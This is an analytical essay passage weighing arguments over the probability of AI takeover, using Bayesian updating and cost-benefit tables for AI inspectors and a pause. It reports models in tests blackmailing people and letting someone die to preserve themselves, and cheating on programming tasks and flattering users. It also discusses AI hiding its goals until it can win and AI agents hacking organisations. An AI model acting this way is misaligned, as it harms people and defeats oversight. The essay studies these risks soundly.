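The book's online appendix lists real incidents. In tests, models blackmailed people and chose to let someone die to preserve themselves. Others cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users or fed their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say such behaviour is to be expected if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognisably human and that it is rare. One reader answered that an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences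 could also cause a disaster.

That reader is right about the danger, but the reply weakens the book's argument. The book's near-certainty rests on the idea that an AI's goals are like a random draw in which almost every outcome is fatal. If training on human writing tends to produce humanlike goals, including bad ones, then the draw isn't close to random. Some people with great power have treated everyone else terribly, but others haven't, so the incidents are better evidence for a substantial risk than for a near-certain one.

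Critics call the theory unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. A poisoner would also smile, so the coworker's friendliness doesn't rule out a plot, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of one.

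Defenders of the book reply that some dangers, such as a system waiting to act until it can win, would appear only in very capable systems, so their absence now isn't surprising. They also argue that if nothing we can observe before superintelligence distinguishes the pessimists' theory from the optimists', then the optimists' prediction that things will go well is just as untestable.

Both replies are correct, but observations that fit both theories equally well can't raise anyone's credence to 95%. Conservation of expected evidence requires anyone who counts the bad incidents as evidence for the pessimists' view to count some of the good behaviour as evidence against it.

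Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidents like those in the appendix were 99% likely if superintelligence will take over and 80% likely if it won't, and that mostly friendly behaviour in ordinary use was 90% likely in the first case and 99% in the second. Together, the two observations would multiply the odds of takeover by about 1.1, moving someone from 5% to 5.6%. Barnett and colleagues wrote before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A reader could add that break-in to the list of incidents, but it would have to be far more surprising than it was to change this result much.

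Almost all of the 8.5 bits would therefore have to come from theory. Barnett and colleagues also dispute the theory. Evolution could only shape people's desires through their genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think it is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution. If a child grows up where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest on loans, you can predict that the child will probably think so too.

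Harms grants that human designers make an important difference, because they can anticipate problems and check for them. But he doubts they will look far enough ahead, and he points out that training still rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons. The upbringing comparison also has a weakness, since children share a human nature that parents don't have to create. Neither comparison settles the outcome.

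Barnett and colleagues also deny that developers get only one try. They expect AI systems to spend a long period being, like Microsoft, hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. Developers can find and fix problems during that time, as they did when they made each generation of GPT models more controllable than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if you tried to enslave young dragons, they would still kill you as adults, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues object to this analogy on the grounds that nobody knows anything about raising dragons.

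Slow growth clearly helps if dangerous systems reveal themselves while they are still weak. It helps much less if they behave well until they can win, because developers would fix only the problems they can see. The book gives good reasons to take this possibility seriously but doesn't show that it is nearly certain. Other critics who are worried about AI agree. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls takeover plausible but rejects a probability above 98%. A review in Lawfare concludes that the thesis is unproven because it depends on open questions about alignment, whether AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system.

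### The case for near-zero risk

Sceptics mainly argue that big changes usually take longer than people expect, that taking control of the world is hard, and that people respond to danger. Someone can believe all three while accepting that AI will become very capable and that some systems will have bad goals.

The record of past predictions supports the first part. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the observations that the world usually doesn't change when people expect tremendous change, and that people are biased toward apocalyptic conclusions. It also lists the argument that financial markets would look different if investors expected superintelligence soon. This is of little use here because it concerns the near term, and the sceptic's claim runs to 2100.

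Expecting slow change is also not enough to justify an estimate of 0.12%. The median sceptic in the collaboration expected AI to displace humans, by 2450, as the main force shaping the future. If the yearly chance were constant from 2023 on, that median would imply about a 12% chance of displacement by 2100. The yearly chance would probably start lower and rise, and people might welcome the change or arrange it themselves. But on the constant-rate assumption, a sceptic who puts takeover at 0.12% must think that a displacement by 2100 would have only about a 1% chance of being a takeover.

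The second part concerns how hard a takeover would be. Bentham's Bulldog points out that John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, couldn't have taken over the world, especially as a disembodied mind in a computer. Past conquerors had armies as well as clever ideas. A superintelligence might also need to run many experiments that people would notice, and there may be no cheap technology that can kill everyone.

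Harms agrees that intelligence alone doesn't conquer anything, but thinks an ambitious AI could acquire whatever else it needs. Software can copy itself almost instantly, operate machines anywhere and pay people to work for it. An AI that couldn't invent exotic weapons could use "robots with guns" or persuade people to hand over control. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, also argues that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if something directed them toward that goal. He argues that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

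The difficulty argument is much stronger against extinction than against takeover. Killing the last few thousand people on remote islands might be extremely hard, but an AI system could control humanity's future without killing them. A sceptic who moves from "AI can't kill everyone" to "AI can't take control" needs a separate argument for the second claim.

The third part, that people will respond, is probably the strongest. A system that could take over would presumably come after many that tried something smaller and failed, and each failure would make people more careful. After Chernobyl, some countries turned away from nuclear power. Companies also have a reason to fix products that misbehave, because they lose customers over them.

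Harms answers that countries didn't close all their nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and are building new ones today. He thinks that after an AI-made biological weapon, governments would be more likely to take over AI research and race one another than to stop it. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* accepts that safety will become essential to making AI useful, but warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. These replies show that people might respond badly or too late, but not that they probably will. Judging from Carlsmith's chain, disagreement about how likely a good response is seems to account for much of the gap between worried people and sceptics.

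Suppose a sceptic grants that some AI system will try to take over before 2100. To succeed, the attempt must get past slow change, the difficulty of winning and people's response. If each of these barriers stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, 0.1% succeed, which is close to the sceptic's 0.12%. That assumption about the barriers doesn't sound extreme.

The weak point in the sceptic's argument is that one cause could defeat all three barriers. If AI improved very quickly and concealed its aims, change would not be slow, winning would be easier, and people would have little warning. Suppose each barrier then stops only half of the attempts that reach it, so 12.5% succeed. If this scenario has a 10% chance, it adds 1.25 percentage points to the risk, about ten times the sceptic's whole estimate. To stay at 0.12%, the sceptic has to give the scenario less than about a 1% chance. A sceptic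 who thinks there is only a 25% chance that any system would attempt a takeover can give it up to about 4%, but that is still a confident claim about technology several decades from now.

### How far the evidence can take each side

The arguments on each side overlap too much for us to give each one a likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios. But the chance that a whole case would look this good if it were wrong still limits how strong the case can be, as it does for a single argument. For the book, that is the chance that the argument for takeover would look this strong even if people were going to build superintelligence and keep control. For the sceptic, it is the chance that the reassuring arguments would look this strong even if AI were going to take over by 2100.

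| Chance the case would look this good if it were wrong | The book can raise 5% to at most | The sceptic can lower 5% to no less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.26% |
| 2.3% | 70% | 0.12% |
| 0.28% | 95% | 0.015% |

Nobody can measure these chances, but some rows are easier to defend than others. Most of the book's evidence would also be present in a future that went well. People would still have noticed that developers don't write an AI's goals by hand, that narrow training can go wrong, and that nobody has tested a superintelligence. The sceptic's evidence has the same problem. If AI were going to take over in 2070, past technologies would still have done no lasting harm, most predictions of upheaval would still have failed, and people would still have reacted to Chernobyl as they did.

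Going as low as 5% seems generous to either side. On that assumption, someone who starts at 5% and counts only the book's arguments could reasonably end up with a probability of about 10% to 50% for takeover if someone builds superintelligence. If they counted only the sceptic's arguments, they could end up at about 0.3% to 3% for takeover by 2100. A reader who finds both cases partly convincing should end up somewhere between the extremes.

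These ranges depend a good deal on the starting probability. Under the same 5% assumption, the book's case could move someone from 50% to 95%, and the sceptic's case could move someone from 1% to as low as 0.05%. Both people might be reasoning correctly from the arguments, but they would still have to defend their starting probabilities, and comparisons with past technologies and past species don't establish a single starting value.

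For someone who starts near 5%, the book's case depends mostly on the assumption that nearly all the goals that survive training are incompatible with human control. If that were well established, the rest of the argument would make takeover likely, though people might still need reasons to think that AI would win. The sceptic's case depends mostly on the assumption that dangerous AI will arrive slowly and visibly enough for people to stop it. Evidence about whether systems hide bad goals bears on both assumptions. If researchers could reliably read a system's goals and kept finding good ones, even as the systems became much more capable, the book's case would lose most of its force. If they kept finding bad goals in systems that had passed every other test, a sceptic could no longer justify an estimate of 0.12% by pointing to the warnings people would get.

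## Stating confidence in public and deciding under uncertainty

Someone can carefully estimate the probability of AI takeover and then state the estimate so vaguely that listeners have to guess what it is. How much the vagueness matters depends on the decision, because a precaution that takes little money or effort can be worth taking whether the probability is 1% or 20%.

### What a listener needs to hear

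A worried speaker might say, "AI is going to take control from us, and everyone who understands it knows that." If she actually thinks takeover is 25% likely, she could say this instead:

> "I think there's about a 25% chance that AI systems will take lasting control from humanity by 2100. I'd say 40% if I knew governments wouldn't intervene. Another month of study could move my 25% to 15% or 35%. I've checked the argument that training can produce goals nobody intended, but I rely on forecasters for how fast AI will advance. If researchers learned to read AI systems' goals and kept finding good ones as the systems got more capable, I'd drop to about 10%."

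A sceptic might say, "There's no evidence that AI will take over, so it won't." A better version would be:

> "I think there's about a 1% chance that AI systems will take lasting control from humanity by 2100, even if governments do nothing special. More study could move my estimate to 0.3% or 3%. I expect dangerous systems to fail in small ways first, and I know from my own work how companies fix faults. I haven't studied whether AI systems can hide their goals, so I rely on colleagues for that. If a company found a system that had hidden a harmful goal through every safety test, I'd raise my estimate to about 4%."

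The two speakers now disagree about the same event with the same deadline. The worried speaker gives both 25% and 40% so that nobody mistakes the conditional 40% for her overall view. The ranges show how resilient each estimate is, as Lewis recommends.

Saying whose reasoning an estimate rests on helps listeners avoid counting the same opinion twice. If a speaker's own reasoning put the risk of AI takeover at 50%, and she lowered her estimate to 25% because many informed people disagree, she should give both numbers.

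If she says she would worry less if researchers found good goals in this way, then by conservation of expected evidence she should become somewhat more worried as years pass without their finding any.

Even someone whose estimate is 95% can fill in every part, whereas the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes only an event and a condition.

### The dispute over forceful speech

In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe should say so plainly, even in policy work. He thinks listeners will find the idea embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to treat the danger as obvious and serious if the speaker does.

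His supporters add that a warning can fail because the public ridicules it, or because politicians privately accept it but do nothing when no other politician seems concerned. Bolder speech makes a warning more likely to be ridiculed but less likely to be ignored, so it suits people who are mostly being ignored. This argument was stronger in 2025 than after the autumn of 2026, when AI risk was regularly in the news.

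Critics answer that expressing more confidence than the arguments support misleads people and loses their trust. Suppose someone thinks each of ten bad events is 30% likely, and announces that each one "will" happen. If those estimates are well calibrated, about seven of the ten announcements will turn out false.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in a January 2026 essay that AI "doomerism" often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thought doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024, but that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he considers disaster plausible but not inevitable. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that Amodei had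 called it a "hidden assumption" that powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, when pessimists had argued for it carefully. The commenter has a point, because a claim that sounds like science fiction can still be true, and criticising its tone doesn't answer the argument for it.

People in this dispute tend to confuse sincerity, meaning whether speakers believe what they say, with calibration and persuasiveness. A speaker can be sincere but badly calibrated, or persuasive without being sincere or well calibrated.

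Soares's advice is mainly about sincerity. Someone who puts the risk at 10% follows it by saying "10%" without apologising, and would go against it by saying "we're all going to die". Someone who puts the risk at 95% also goes against it by telling a senator that AI "poses some risks". Critics who think 95% is unjustified should therefore dispute the number and the reasons for it. If they only persuade the speaker to sound less sure, the senator will know less about what the speaker believes.

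Listeners treat a confident tone as a sign of strong evidence, so a person who says "10%" in a tone of certainty can still mislead them. One solution is to be forceful about what people should do and exact about the probability, as in "I think there's a 10% chance that this kills us, and we shouldn't accept that."

There is little evidence about which style persuades better. Soares's Harvard talk made newcomers more worried, but nobody gave a more cautious version to a similar audience for comparison. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto credits the researcher Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, with taking safety concerns mainstream. AI agents had also hacked several organisations that summer, so it is hard to tell how much Coxon's words contributed.

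Alberto also says that some people called Amodei's next essay, in September, marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough. Alberto takes Amodei at his word, because readers can look for flaws in the proposal without doubting his motives. This seems right, since an executive can be correct or mistaken about the risk whatever his motives.

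### How the public statements of autumn 2026 worded uncertainty

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) is more direct about what companies should do than about what will happen. He writes that they must slow the pace at which they improve AI, and he states as fact that progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer. His forecast, however, is a "worry" that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

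The forecast has a date and is conditional on the agents becoming more capable while remaining about as misaligned. It gives no probability, and the phrase "could be capable" makes it hard to score. If nobody has seen such a botnet by September 2027, Amodei can still say that agents were capable of building one. He could have given the probability that outside evaluators will find agents able to build one by then. His own plan would place such evaluators inside AI companies.

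In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the view that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He says the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. That is true, but a person can still give an overall probability that allows for both careful and careless development. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he doesn't say how small, or how likely people are to make those choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but this statement doesn't specify what evidence would convince the company.

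In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain their evidence in more detail. They ask whether AI systems that do AI research could build better AI researchers, and so compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

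How fast AI could progress depends partly on whether research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues measure this with a quantity *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years.

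They list possible obstacles, including too little computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months. They call the evidence "mixed and in some cases indirect". They also name data that would improve their estimates, such as how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. Readers can therefore see what the claim depends on and what could change it.

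Chan and colleagues give no overall probability, however, so readers have to interpret the word "could". They write that automated research could trigger an intelligence explosion, that people could then lose control of AI systems, and that this could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction. The probability of all three is 0.8% if each "could" means a 20% chance given the step before, and 51% if each means 80%. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* attributes another warning from that month to Anthropic researchers. They reportedly said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which someone could say whether they put the probability at 0.1% or 90%.

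More than 20 authors may have been able to agree on "could" but not on a number. They could have published the range of their individual estimates to show readers how much they disagreed.

Summaries of the paper left out some of its caution. Its abstract calls the evidence "preliminary" but doesn't mention that it is mixed. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, doesn't mention this either. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports the authors as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, and only later that they consider it far from certain. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, keeps "could" and notes that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Speakers can put the probability and the main condition in the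 sentence reporters are most likely to quote.

### When a decision doesn't need a precise credence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's proposal in September. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he said, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither man's statement included a probability of catastrophe, and they may not agree on one, since people with quite different credences can support the same action.

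The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose takeover has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a precaution costing *C* would prevent a share *e* of takeovers. The precaution is worth its cost if

p × e × L > C

which is the same as

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. Putting outside inspectors at every leading AI company would cost $10 billion and prevent one takeover in ten. For someone who thinks a takeover has a 1% chance of happening, inspectors reduce the expected loss by 1% × 10% × $100 trillion, or $100 billion. For someone who thinks the chance is 20%, they reduce it by $2 trillion. Both figures are far above the $10 billion cost, so both people should want inspectors.

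Suppose an AI takeover would cause a loss of $100 trillion, and a long pause in AI development would halve the chance of one but cost $5 trillion in delayed medicines and lost growth. If the chance of takeover without a pause is 1%, the pause reduces the expected loss by $500 billion, a tenth of its cost. If the chance is 20%, the pause reduces the expected loss by $10 trillion, twice its cost.

| Credence in takeover | Benefit of inspectors | Worth $10 billion? | Benefit of a pause | Worth $5 trillion? |
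|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | No | $5 billion | No |
| 0.12% | $12 billion | Yes | $60 billion | No |
| 1% | $100 billion | Yes | $500 billion | No |
| 20% | $2 trillion | Yes | $10 trillion | Yes |
| 95% | $9.5 trillion | Yes | $47.5 trillion | Yes |

On these figures, inspectors are worthwhile at any credence above 0.1%, and a pause is worthwhile at any credence above 10%. People deciding only about inspectors therefore don't need to settle whether the risk is 1% or 20%. People deciding about a pause need to know whether the risk is above 10%, but not whether it is 20% or 95%.

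The thresholds depend on the other numbers, and people disagree about those too. If a takeover would be ten times as bad, a pause becomes worthwhile at credences above 1%. A precaution can even do harm. Amodei thinks that companies like his would leave AI to authoritarian powers if they stopped building it. If that made takeover more likely, a higher credence in takeover would be a stronger reason to oppose a pause. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse its powers to slow every company except one it favours.

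Gathering evidence can be worth a lot when a credence is near a threshold and not very resilient. For a person at 5%, the pause isn't worth its cost. Suppose making companies report how much of their research AI does has a 25% chance of raising her credence to 15% and a 75% chance of lowering it to about 1.7%. At 15%, a pause would save $7.5 trillion and cost $5 trillion, for a net gain of $2.5 trillion. A 25% chance of that gain makes the reports worth $625 billion to her, provided they arrive while a pause is still possible. Chan and colleagues worry that events could move too fast, so they want governments to prepare responses in advance and use them as evidence comes in.

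### Unknown risks and tiny ones

In a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Scott Alexander named the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

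Treating an unknown probability as zero is a mistake. Someone who has no idea whether the risk of AI takeover is 0.01%, 1% or 20%, and thinks each equally likely, should put the risk at about 7%. On the figures above, that is more than enough to justify inspectors but not enough to justify a pause. Cowen is right that nobody can foresee the results of stopping AI either, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour stopping.

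The opposite error is to base policy on any small probability because the stakes are so high. If a person values humanity's whole future at a billion times $100 trillion, a risk of one in ten billion is enough to justify the pause. Nobody can distinguish that risk from one a thousand times smaller. The same reasoning supports the opposite policy, because there is surely at least a one in ten billion chance that a pause would leave humanity without the technology to survive some other disaster. The decision then depends on which scenario the person happened to think of.

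To avoid this error, people can compare the chance of disaster with and without the precaution, and ask for evidence that sets the danger apart from the countless others anyone could imagine. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 1% or 10% isn't relying on a tiny probability, though critics sometimes accuse everyone who worries about takeover of this error. Most homeowners buy insurance even though fewer than one home in a hundred catches fire in a given year.

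Chan and colleagues argue that the high stakes justify serious attention to an intelligence explosion, although much about it is uncertain. That is a good argument for the reporting rules they propose, which impose a small enough burden to make sense even if one thinks an explosion is unlikely. They also ask governments to consider limits on how fast AI capabilities can increase. Those limits could be far more burdensome, and it is hard to judge whether they would be worthwhile without at least a rough estimate of how likely an explosion is.
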